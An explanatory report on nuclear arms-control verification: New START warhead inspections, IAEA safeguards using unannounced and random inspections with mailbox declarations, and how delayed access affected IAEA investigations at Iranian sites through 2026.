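The count worked only if the missiles at the base were the ones that belonged there. Each missile's owner gave it a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, and entered it in the database. Inspectors could read the identifier on the missile they had chosen and on every spare missile at the site. If the host had used the hour before the freeze to swap an overloaded missile for a compliant one from a depot, inspectors could have found the replacement's identifier listed in the database under the depot.

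The treaty also required notices when weapons changed status. A side had five days to report removing a missile from its launcher, and had to give 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that such notices helped each side follow missile movements by satellite. To exploit the warning before an inspection, a side therefore had to produce a false record that agreed with the database, the notices and the satellite photographs.

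These checks had limits. The five-day allowance was longer than the warning period, so a missile could be out of its launcher during an inspection before the notice was due. The identifiers were also on the missiles rather than the warheads, so the system could not trace a warhead that a crew had removed. This is why the freeze banned work on reentry vehicles.

### The Potemkin criticism

American opponents of the treaty called its inspections "Potemkin verification", after the Russian minister who supposedly built sham villages to impress Catherine the Great. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I. It also ended the permanent American presence outside the missile plant at Votkinsk. Inspectors could go only to declared sites, and Russia would have more than two days to prepare what they would see.

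Supporters replied that the number of sites had fallen faster than the number of inspections. START I had covered about 70 sites in four former Soviet republics, while New START covered 35, all in Russia. New START therefore allowed roughly one inspection a year for every two sites, up from two for every five under START I. A Type One inspection also combined a check of the base's data with a warhead count, which were separate inspections under START I.

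The complaint about declared sites applied almost as well to START I. Its "suspect-site inspections" covered only facilities on an agreed list, such as certain missile factories, according to the U.S. State Department's text. Each one also counted as one of the year's ordinary data inspections.

The critics were right that New START, like the INF Treaty, relied on satellites and other intelligence to find missiles hidden outside declared sites. The loss of the Votkinsk monitors made finding them harder, because satellites cannot show what is inside a railway wagon. But the Potemkin comparison fits the declared bases poorly. To stage a warhead count, a base would have had to prepare every missile the inspectors might choose.

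In 2019, General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, told Congress that the treaty's monitoring gave the United States useful insight into Russia's forces. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main American complaints by then were about weapons the treaty did not cover, including new Russian systems and China's entire arsenal.

### How the inspections ended

The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They extended the treaty for another five years in February 2021, but inspections did not resume.

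In August 2022, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection. It argued that Western sanctions and flight restrictions kept its own inspectors from travelling, and cited a clause that allowed exemptions in exceptional circumstances. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* had given as examples an air base supporting a military operation and a site damaged by a natural disaster, and had said that exemptions should be infrequent. Russia applied the clause to all its sites at once. That November, Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in the podcast *New New START or New Finish?* how anyone could carry out on-site inspections during a conventional war.

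President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023 but promised to respect its numerical limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017, revised 2024) states that both countries had stayed within the limits since 2018. Without inspections, satellite observations of silos and submarines could still give some support for that statement, but satellites could not count the warheads inside.

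The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mentioned a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for a year if Washington did the same. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said in July that the Americans had confirmed they were ready to use their "return potential", or capacity to put stored warheads back on missiles (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). A warhead count would have shown whether they had done so.

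Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that the United States and Russia were not in talks, and that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at just over 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

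On 19 November 2026, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that they set no timetable, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps in the joint statement towards limiting their arsenals. In December 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had a treaty right to inspect the other's missiles.

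## Nuclear safeguards: unannounced and randomly timed inspections

Nuclear safeguards cover gas, powder and fuel that plants receive, process and ship every day, whereas the missile treaties covered a few thousand large objects that were mostly stationary. Inspectors who visit a plant once a month can miss much of this material, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes some of its visits unpredictable. At certain plants, it also has operators record what each container holds before anyone there knows whether an inspector will come to check.

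### What the agency checks

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members other than the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The state reports its stocks and every change in them. Inspectors compare the reports with each plant's books, and check the books against the material itself by counting and weighing containers, measuring their radiation and taking samples.

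Much of this work concerns uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of it, most power-reactor fuel up to 5 per cent and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the agency's targets. For low-enriched uranium (below 20 per cent), inspectors should have a 50 per cent chance of detecting within a year the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235. For highly enriched uranium, they should detect within a month, with "high confidence", the loss of 25 kilograms. The agency calls each of these amounts a significant quantity.

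Advance notice does less harm to an audit of nuclear material than to a search for missiles. If a plant has sent uranium to a secret workshop, the uranium will still be missing when inspectors arrive after a week's notice. The operator's best option is to borrow a replacement from another plant during that week, so that inspectors count the same material twice. The IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary lists two remedies: inspecting both plants at about the same time, or arriving at short notice on a random date.

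### The notice rules

Most states' safeguards agreements follow a 1972 model text, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. Paragraph 83 sets the normal notice periods, and paragraph 84 allows inspections without notice. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, which the agency calls complementary access.

| Type of visit | Minimum notice |
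|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection of most other plants | One week |
| Check of the state's first report, or of changes since then | One week |
| Check of material entering or leaving the country | 24 hours |
| Special inspection, when the state's information is inadequate | As soon as possible after consulting the state |
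| Unannounced routine inspection | None |
| Complementary access | 24 hours |
| Complementary access to another part of a site during a visit there | Two hours, or less in exceptional cases |

The notice for a routine inspection must name the inspectors, the plant and the dates. If the inspectors are coming from abroad, the agency must also say where and when the team will enter the country. The state therefore learns of the visit and the site at the same time, whereas INF inspectors named the site only after they had landed. Paragraph 83 does not bar movements out of the plant between the notice and the inspectors' arrival.

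Paragraph 84 allows the agency to make "a portion" of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. It also limits the surprise by requiring the agency to take the plant's operating programme into account and, where practicable, to tell the state in which general periods it expects both announced and unannounced inspections. An operator could thus know that an unannounced visit was likely in the spring. Routine inspectors may go only to strategic points agreed beforehand by the state and the agency, so even an unannounced team cannot search the building next door.

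The Additional Protocol partly fills that gap. Inspectors already at a plant can ask to see another building on the same site, and the state must normally let them in within two hours. They may look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces to collect particles. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial or weapons-related secrets, provided that inspectors can still make the checks needed to rule out undeclared material.

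Two hours is far too short to remove uranium particles from a workshop, but the host often has more warning than that. The two-hour rule applies during a visit that the agency may have announced a day or a week earlier. A host that fears questions about one building can start cleaning it as soon as it hears that inspectors are coming.

### Why enrichment plants resisted surprise

A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. One machine separates very little uranium, so a plant connects hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. The same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material, depending mainly on how the operator connects and feeds them. Inspectors therefore wanted to see the cascade halls, but the halls held the centrifuge designs that operators most wanted to hide. These designs are valuable trade secrets, and a visitor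 who learned enough about them could help another country build a secret plant.

In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. They were allowed outside the sensitive area, but from there they could not verify that the plant was enriching uranium only to the declared level. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disputes delayed agreement on a safeguards method for more than a decade.

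The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which began in November 1980, brought together the six countries that held centrifuge technology (the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), the IAEA, and the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, Euratom. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium jointly and tried to form a common position. By late 1981, according to Walker, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo.

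The need for notice came largely from the risk that inspectors would see something secret, as an American contribution to the talks shows. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, considered giving sealed radiation detectors to the plant's own staff, who would carry them around the hall while the inspector waited outside. Because the inspector would have seen nothing secret, the plant would have needed hardly any notice. But the agency would have had to prove from a distance where each detector was and whether the staff had used it properly. Gordon and colleagues considered this the most technically difficult option and doubted that it was feasible.

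In early 1983, the participants settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Operators would let inspectors into the cascade hall within two hours of a request, four to 12 times a year for plants of the size then in use. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, presents this as the best way to get credible safeguards while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on operators. Operators cared about the limit on frequency because each visit gave an outsider another look at the machines.

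Inspections of the hall described as "unannounced" can still come with notice. Inspectors can arrive at the plant without warning, but they can also ask to enter the hall during a routine inspection that they announced a week before. The operator then has a week to prepare, and the only thing it doesn't know is whether they will ask.

### What can change in two hours

In two hours, the staff of a cascade hall can cover control panels, close valves and put away tools. They might also disconnect a cylinder of undeclared uranium from the pipes that feed the cascades and move it elsewhere. Because of this possibility, Boyer and colleagues proposed cameras at the feed and withdrawal points, which the agency could switch on when it announced the inspection.

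Rearranging the cascades takes longer. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, modelled an operator who takes ten cascades that normally enrich natural uranium to 5 per cent and feeds the output of nine of them into the tenth, which enriches it to 94 per cent. The operator has to lay new pipes, install new feed and withdrawal stations, and then wait for the gas to settle at its new levels. Goldston and his colleagues expect the plumbing to take longer than the settling. A crew could hardly undo this work between the inspectors' request for access and their entry. Cutting into the pipes also releases uranium gas, which reacts with moisture in the air to form particles that inspectors can collect. Detection is harder at a plant whose pipes and valves already allow both arrangements, because its staff might be able to switch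 back quickly.

The gaps between visits are a more serious weakness than the two hours. Goldston and colleagues calculated that a plant one-eighth the size of a large commercial one, with a month's production of 5 per cent uranium in store, could make 1.7 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium in three days once its cascades were ready. If the plumbing work on the cascades and the enrichment together took ten days, twelve randomly timed visits a year would have only a 28 per cent chance of at least one falling in that period, and four visits an 11 per cent chance.

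The operator could also report that the cascades were out of service for maintenance. If this happened often, inspectors could not go and check every time. Goldston and colleagues suggested permanent instruments to help the agency decide when to go. For example, it could put seals on the ports where an operator might connect new pipes, and install detectors for the gas that escapes when someone opens a port.

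### The flow-verification problem

Cascade inspections mainly guard against the production of highly enriched uranium. A fuel factory has no cascades. It receives cylinders of low-enriched uranium gas, turns the gas into solid fuel and ships finished fuel assemblies to reactors. The operator can stop once a year and count everything, but most of the year's uranium has left by then. A dishonest operator could remove some of the uranium and record a full shipment.

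Inspectors could check the whole flow by living at the factory, or by making the operator keep every item until their next scheduled visit. Pacific Northwest Laboratory warned in a study for the agency's American support programme that full verification could take a great deal of inspection effort. If inspectors come on known dates and the operator doesn't have to keep every item for them, the operator can limit any cheating to items that arrive and leave between visits.

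Short-notice random inspections rely on sampling. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) gives three conditions under which checking a few items supports a conclusion about all of them. Every item must have a chance of being selected. The operator must declare each item's contents before learning which items inspectors will check. The operator must also not alter any item after learning the selection and before the check.

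The agency meets the first condition by choosing its dates at random and requiring the operator to hold each item for an agreed number of days. If a cylinder stays for two weeks, a visit at any time in those two weeks can cover it. To meet the second condition, the operator submits a mailbox declaration, usually every day, and cannot change it afterwards without being noticed. When the inspectors arrive, they open the mailbox, list the items still within their holding period and draw a random sample. Seals on the chosen items help to meet the third condition.

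The order of declaration and inspection matters as much here as in a New START warhead count. Suppose that an operator has taken uranium out of one cylinder and wants its books to show that cylinder as full. If it can fill in the books after the inspectors arrive, it can enter the true weight of every cylinder still on the premises and a false weight for one that has already left. Every measurement will then agree with the books. With a mailbox, the operator has to declare the weight on the day it fills the cylinder. Inspectors can then catch a false entry at any point during the holding time, and the operator cannot correct it once they arrive. Some proposals for checking AI training would use a cryptographic commitment for the same purpose.

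### The trial in South Carolina

The agency tried the method in 1993 at a Westinghouse fuel factory in Columbia, South Carolina. The mailbox was a desktop computer sealed in an aluminium box, with only its floppy-disk drive accessible from outside. Each day, the staff inserted a disk listing the cylinders and fuel assemblies that had arrived, changed, entered the process or left. The computer dated every entry, and the factory also faxed the data to Vienna. Over six months, the mailbox recorded about 2,700 events involving 1,000 assemblies.

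Between March and August, inspectors made eight visits without notice. Fishbone and colleagues write that everyone involved made "great efforts" to avoid giving the dates away. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* (1995), a later account of the trial, says the inspectors mostly travelled straight from Canada, where the agency has a regional office.

On a typical visit, the mailbox listed about 160 assemblies at the factory, of which about 24 were still within the planned holding time. The inspectors identified these 24 by their tags, tested about three with a gamma-ray detector and measured about two others more precisely with neutrons. Over eight visits, roughly 190 assemblies were open to selection and inspectors tested 40. Forty is a small share of 1,000, but if 5 per cent of all entries had been false, and every assembly had been equally likely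 to be in the sample, 40 perfect tests would have had an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one false entry.

The factory made about 80 per cent of the later assembly entries within a day. Another 15 per cent came after three days because nobody used the mailbox at weekends. The factory had more trouble holding assemblies for the planned time, which was seven days at first and four days in July and August, because they were sometimes needed sooner for production. About 20 per cent of the packed assemblies had stayed for four days or less, and 1.5 per cent for only one day. An assembly that stays for one day is a seventh as likely to be there during a random visit as one that stays for a week, and a factory that was cheating would move the false assemblies out first.

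The inspectors also found mismatches between the mailbox, the factory's own lists and the items on the floor. Fishbone and colleagues attribute them to material moving during the inspection, limits of the software, items that inspectors could not reach and errors in the data. The inspectors resolved the mismatches by examining documents and asking the staff. If a dishonest factory had made a false entry, it would have appeared as another mismatch that needed explaining.

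The trial showed that a working factory could operate under the procedure, but it did not measure how well the inspectors would have detected deliberate cheating.

### A worked example

A hypothetical plant fills one cylinder a day and holds each for 14 days, so 14 are always available. Inspectors come on 14 random days a year and each time measure seven of the 14 cylinders without error. The operator removes uranium from five cylinders during the year and declares them full.

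If the five are far enough apart that no two are there together, a false cylinder is on site on 70 of the 365 days. Inspectors then have an even chance of picking it, so q, the chance that one visit catches a false entry, is (70/365) × 0.5, or about 9.6 per cent. Over 14 visits, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.096)^14 ≈ 76 per cent

The operator does better by cheating on five days in a row. Inspectors who come at the right time are then almost sure to pick a false cylinder, but they can find one on only 18 days.

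| Arrangement | Chance of catching at least one false entry in a year |
|---|---|
| Mailbox, false entries spread out | 76% |
| Mailbox, false entries on five consecutive days | 47% |
| Mailbox, false entries spread out, operator learns of each visit a week ahead | About half |
| Mailbox, operator learns of each visit two weeks ahead | 0 |
| No mailbox, operator declares after inspectors arrive | 0 |

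The visits in the last row are as frequent and as surprising as those in the first, but they catch nothing because the operator can make its declaration match whatever the inspectors are about to measure. The plant that receives a short-weight cylinder might still complain, unless it is colluding with the operator.

The rows with a leak show that the mailbox makes a short warning less useful to the operator. A day's warning may be enough to drive the evidence away from a missile base, but an operator using the mailbox that learns on Monday of a visit on Tuesday has already made 13 days of declarations that it cannot change. To be certain of avoiding detection, the operator has to know about each visit a full holding time in advance. A shorter warning helps only if the operator can put the uranium back into the cylinder, or swap the cylinder for a full one, before the inspectors select that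 cylinder.

Holding material costs the operator money and takes up storage space, while visits take up the agency's staff time. Boyer and colleagues worked out which combinations of visits and holding time would meet the 50 per cent target at a medium-sized enrichment plant. Six visits a year required the operator to hold cylinders for 32 days, ten visits for 20 days, 14 visits for 14 days and 18 visits for 11 days. In each case, visits multiplied by days comes to roughly 200. They thought both sides could accept ten to 14 visits.

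### When the mailbox fails

A mailbox helps inspectors catch only false statements about items the operator has declared. An operator could also connect an unrecorded cylinder to an enrichment plant, enrich the uranium in it and remove the product. To detect this, Boyer and colleagues proposed that operators also declare which cylinders are connected to the plant and when. Inspectors arriving at random times would compare the list with the cylinders connected to the pipes.

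In their example, the operator of a plant with 1,000 units of capacity declares 800 and secretly uses the rest. The operator needs 19 days to make a significant quantity and avoids the two weeks of the annual stocktaking, when it knows that inspectors will be there. Thirteen random visits in the remaining 351 days have a 51 per cent chance of catching it. Cheating more slowly is riskier under this system. With half as much secret capacity, the undeclared cylinders would have to stay connected for about 37 days, and seven visits would give about the same chance of detection.

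*The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021) notes that uranium cylinders do not carry unique identifiers. Inspectors who check the connected cylinders can therefore confirm that the declared number is connected, but not that they are the declared ones.

Their paper describes a different solution at Georges Besse II, a large French enrichment plant. Since November 2020, the IAEA has used data from the scales under every connected cylinder. The plant shares the data every ten minutes, and they go straight into the inspectors' custody, so each transfer is in effect a mailbox declaration. An undeclared cylinder would upset the balance between what enters and what leaves. The operator no longer has to hold cylinders for inspection, and the IAEA has cut its inspection days at the plant by 60 per cent. But the scales belong to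 the operator, so the agency has kept its unannounced visits to check that the data are genuine.

The quality of measurements and the timing of declarations also matter. A simple gamma-ray check can confirm that a fuel assembly contains uranium without showing that a small amount is missing. If staff enter their data late, they can wait to see whether inspectors come before deciding what to declare.

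### How surprise leaks

An inspection without formal notice can still be easy to predict. The state knows who might arrive because it can accept or reject each inspector in advance, with 30 days to answer. If an inspector needs a new visa for each trip, the application reveals the visit. A long-term visa avoids this, but airlines and border officers still see the inspector first, and someone could phone the plant before the inspector arrives. The Canadian office helped in the American trial because inspectors did not have to start from Vienna.

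Under paragraph 89 of the model agreement, the state may send escorts with the inspectors as long as this does not delay the inspection. Escorts who live near the plant can easily join in time, but if they work in a distant capital, the agency must either call them beforehand, which reveals the visit, or wait for them at the gate.

Registration at the gate takes more time because guards must check identities and the plant must brief visitors on safety and issue radiation badges. There are further delays inside. In South Carolina, staff took about an hour and a quarter to produce a list of the factory's stock, and inspectors usually needed about three hours from their arrival to identify the assemblies they would check. The operator's declarations were already locked in the mailbox, so it could not use this time to rewrite them.

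The IAEA glossary distinguishes unannounced inspections from random ones, for which the agency draws the date by chance. Operators can predict unannounced inspections weeks ahead if they follow a regular pattern, such as the first Tuesday of every month. Boyer and colleagues mention that the agency had sometimes carried out extra checks at an operator's request, or right after an unannounced visit, so that a shipment could leave on time. This gave operators some influence over when inspectors came. If inspectors never work at weekends, an item that arrives on Friday evening and leaves on Sunday will avoid inspection, even if weekday visits are random.

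### Fordow, January 2023

After Iran decided in November 2022 to enrich uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, the IAEA obtained tighter monitoring that included unannounced inspections. According to Gulf News' *UN starts stricter checks after Iran boosts nuclear enrichment*, which draws partly on a confidential IAEA report, inspectors made an unannounced visit on 21 January 2023. They found that Iran had connected two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced Iranian model, in a way "substantially different" from what it had declared.

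Iran then told the agency that it had switched to this arrangement on 16 January, and it amended its declaration on 25 January. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that the inspector had misinterpreted what he saw and that Iran had explained the matter the same day. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that Iran had made a substantial change to its production of highly enriched uranium without telling the agency beforehand, which he called inconsistent with its safeguards agreement. By Iran's own dates, the change came five days before the visit and the amended declaration four days after it, which supports Grossi on the sequence of events.

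Samples from the point where the cascades' product came out contained particles enriched to nearly 84 per cent, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of May 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). That is far above the declared 60 per cent and close to weapons grade. The particles prove that some uranium reached this level, but not how much or whether anyone intended it.

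Surprise probably mattered more for the first finding than for the second. An ordinary routine inspection at Fordow would have required at least 24 hours' notice. The Institute describes one of the two cascades as easy to modify, so the staff might have had time to restore the declared arrangement, although there is no evidence that they would have tried. The particles would have been much harder to remove in a day. Inspectors also visited Fordow regularly, so they would probably have noticed a lasting change eventually, but the unannounced visit let them notice it within five days. All of these inspections depended on Iran letting the inspectors in. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors could not get into most of the country's safeguarded facilities in the months after the military attacks of 2025.

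## Iran: what delay removed and what it left behind

At Fordow, inspectors arrived without warning and found a change made five days earlier. At other Iranian sites, the IAEA waited months or years for access, and satellite images often showed construction or demolition in the meantime. The length of the wait does not explain very well what inspectors found. Traces of enriched uranium survived the renovation of one workshop, but inspectors found nothing in the soil of a demolished site.

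### How swipe sampling works

The IAEA's main way of dealing with a delayed inspection is environmental sampling, which it adopted in the 1990s. Work with uranium scatters tiny particles, which inspectors collect by wiping floors, ledges and ventilation grilles with cotton cloths about ten centimetres square. They wear fresh gloves and seal each cloth in two bags so that dust from their clothes or another site does not contaminate it.

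Laboratories then look for uranium particles around a thousandth of a millimetre across. A particle that size contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure the share of uranium-235 with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. The laboratories test particles one by one because the natural uranium in ordinary dust could hide a few enriched particles if they measured only the average for the whole cloth.

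A hypothetical example shows why cleaning often fails. Suppose work in a room has left a million particles, and the inspectors' cloths pick up one in every 200 that remain after cleaning. If cleaners remove 99.9 per cent of the particles, 1,000 are left, and the chance of collecting at least one is 1 − (199/200)^1000, or more than 99 per cent. If they remove 99.99 per cent, 100 are left, and the chance is still 39 per cent. The cleaners cannot see the particles, so they do not know how many remain. Dust settles in cracks, ducts and drains, and mops and shoes carry it into other rooms. Demolishing the building and carting away the rubble can remove far more particles than repainting it.

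A uranium particle's composition doesn't show when the particle arrived at a site or how much uranium people handled there. The particle may also have come in on second-hand equipment, a possibility that complicated the investigation of the Kalaye Electric workshop.

### Kalaye Electric, 2003

In February 2003, Iran acknowledged that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz. It also admitted making centrifuge parts at the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran, but said it had never tested centrifuges with nuclear material there or anywhere else. The IAEA asked to visit the workshop and take samples.

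| Date in 2003 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Iran declines the request |
| March | Iran lets inspectors into parts of the workshop |
| May | Iran lets them see all of it, but not take samples |
| 10–13 July | Iran refuses sampling again |
| 9–12 August | Inspectors take samples |
| 16 September | The IAEA discusses the results with Iran: particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium |
| 21 October | Iran admits testing centrifuges there with uranium gas |

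These dates come from the IAEA's June 2003 report to its Board of Governors, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, and from the follow-up reports it issued in August and November.

Iran refused on the legal ground that such visits and sampling would be compulsory only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not yet accepted. The IAEA acknowledged that Iran did not have to declare a workshop that only made centrifuge parts, and based its request on Iran's promise of transparency.

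Inspectors waited nearly six months for samples. When they returned in August, they noticed "considerable modification of the premises" since March. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the work might make the samples less accurate and make it harder to verify what Iran had done there.

The enriched particles still survived, and inspectors had two other clues that renovating the workshop could not affect. In March, they had found that a cylinder of imported uranium gas weighed less than Iran had declared. Iran said that 1.9 kilograms had leaked through faulty valves, and later suggested that summer heat of up to 55 degrees had contributed. The agency's centrifuge experts had also concluded that Iran could not have reached the level of technology at Natanz without testing machines with uranium gas. According to the IAEA, Iranian officials eventually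 said that the missing 1.9 kilograms had been used in tests at Kalaye, and that they had told the valve story to conceal this.

The source of the highly enriched particles was harder to establish. Iran said that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 per cent in centrifuges, and that the particles had come in on imported parts. Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* quotes a diplomat who found it suspicious that the particles were concentrated at Kalaye and Natanz, which hinted that "someone brought material or equipment and then removed it." But contaminated centrifuge parts would produce the same pattern. In 2005, after comparing samples with parts from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that the evidence tended to support Iran's account of most of these particles. The sampling had helped to expose a false denial, but it did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium.

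### Lavizan-Shian, 2003–2004

Lavizan-Shian, in north-eastern Tehran, had housed a military research centre. According to Iran Watch's *Lavizan-Shian Technological Research Center*, Iranian officials said they had founded the centre in 1989 for "nuclear defense" and to advise the Ministry of Defence. Satellite photographs showed that Iran demolished it between August 2003 and May 2004.

Inspectors visited on 28 June 2004, a month or two after the last of those photographs. Their main obstacle was that the buildings were already gone, rather than a lack of access. Gulf News reported that their soil samples contained no trace of nuclear material, and that Washington accused Iran of having removed a substantial amount of topsoil. Iran said the buildings were demolished because the city of Tehran wanted the land back. The IAEA told its board that November that the demolition would have made nuclear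 material very hard to detect in the soil. The agency could not verify what had gone on in the buildings.

Some evidence had left the site before the demolition. Iran showed inspectors two machines for measuring radioactivity in people's bodies that might have stood there, and let them take samples. In 2006, the IAEA also sampled vacuum equipment at a university linked to the centre and found a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium. Iran attributed the particles to contact with imported centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later judged that this was not inconsistent with its data. In 2022, the IAEA concluded, mainly from documents, that Iran had worked on an undeclared disc of uranium metal at Lavizan-Shian in 2003. The demolition had prevented inspectors from learning this from the site, but records survived elsewhere.

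The particles can also survive demolition. Iran tore down most of the buildings at Varamin, a suspected uranium-processing site near Tehran, in 2004. The IAEA asked to visit in January 2020 and had to wait about seven months, but the samples it took still contained processed uranium.

### Parchin, 2012–2015

Parchin is a large military complex south-east of Tehran. In November 2011, the IAEA reported information that Iran had installed a steel chamber there in 2000 to contain explosive tests useful for designing a nuclear weapon. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing unusual, but they had not known about the building said to house the chamber. In early 2012, they asked to see it. Iran refused, describing Parchin as a conventional military base and insisting that both sides first agree on rules for the wider investigation.

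From February 2012, satellite photographs showed crews knocking down smaller buildings, scraping away soil and covering the main building. Water ran from the main building, and workers later laid asphalt nearby. The IAEA obtained samples only on 20 September 2015, more than three and a half years after its request. Even then, Iranian staff took the samples by wiping surfaces while the agency monitored them by camera. The IAEA said its procedures guaranteed the samples were authentic. Critics objected that Iran was collecting evidence against itself.

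Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, visited the building the same day and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation. The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that seemed to have been chemically processed. In its final assessment that December, the IAEA considered two particles too few to indicate work with nuclear material. It also found that its information did not support Iran's claim to have stored chemicals for explosives in the building. It concluded that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

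Both sides could therefore claim support from the result. Those who believed in the chamber could point to the work on the site and the unconvincing explanation. Sceptics such as Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspections director who had long argued that the evidence for the chamber was weak, could point out that no inspector ever saw it. Swipe samples were also less likely to settle the question at Parchin than at an enrichment workshop, because explosive tests can use substitute metals and leave no uranium.

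The same assessment concluded that Iran had run a coordinated set of weapons-related studies before the end of 2003, and the board then closed its inquiry into Iran's past activities. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, still cites that decision against new accusations in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

### Turquzabad, 2018–2019

In September 2018, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the United Nations that Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, and was moving it out. Iranian media called it a carpet-cleaning works. The IAEA took samples there in February 2019, about five months after the speech. The agency was responsible for part of the delay, since it said it would not take outside intelligence at face value.

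By then the shipping containers that had stood in the yard were gone. The samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, and later analysis also identified some low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium. Iran denied having kept nuclear material there and suggested that someone might have contaminated the site as sabotage. In May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. It did not know where the material or equipment had gone. The particles were good evidence of what the containers had held, but they did not show where the containers were.

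That conclusion came in a wider report on undeclared sites. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) explains that the agency had paused investigations of such sites in 2015 and begun a major new one in 2019. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls the case that Iran had breached its obligations clear and compelling, but notes that some of the activities dated from before 2003. On 12 June 2025, the board declared Iran in non-compliance, citing its failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over these sites.

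### Lost evidence and added suspicion

Delay harms an inspection by giving the host time to destroy evidence. It also makes the host look guilty, fairly or not. We can separate the two effects with some arithmetic.

Suppose inspectors see a 30 per cent chance that a site hosted secret nuclear work, and that sampling would find traces at nine out of ten sites where such work took place if nobody had altered them. If they go at once and the samples are clean, they should lower their estimate to about 4 per cent. Now suppose the host stalls and rebuilds the site first, which cuts the chance of finding traces of real violations to one in five. If innocent hosts do this as often as guilty ones, the delay is not evidence either way, and clean samples lower the estimate only to 26 per cent. If guilty hosts do it six times as often as innocent ones, the estimate should rise to 67 per cent even after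 clean samples.

In this example, lost evidence accounts for the rise from 4 to 26 per cent, and suspicion accounts for the rise from 26 to 67 per cent. Both effects harm an innocent host, which can no longer clear itself with a clean result once it has rebuilt the site.

Satellite images add to the suspicion because they show when the work began. A host that repaints a room indoors can pass it off as routine maintenance, but at Parchin anyone could see that the digging had started within weeks of the request. The images are poor evidence of purpose, however. In February 2026, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) noted activity at the bombed plants at Natanz and Fordow, but said the agency could not confirm its purpose without access.

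### After the attacks of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors see it immediately. They planned to go the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

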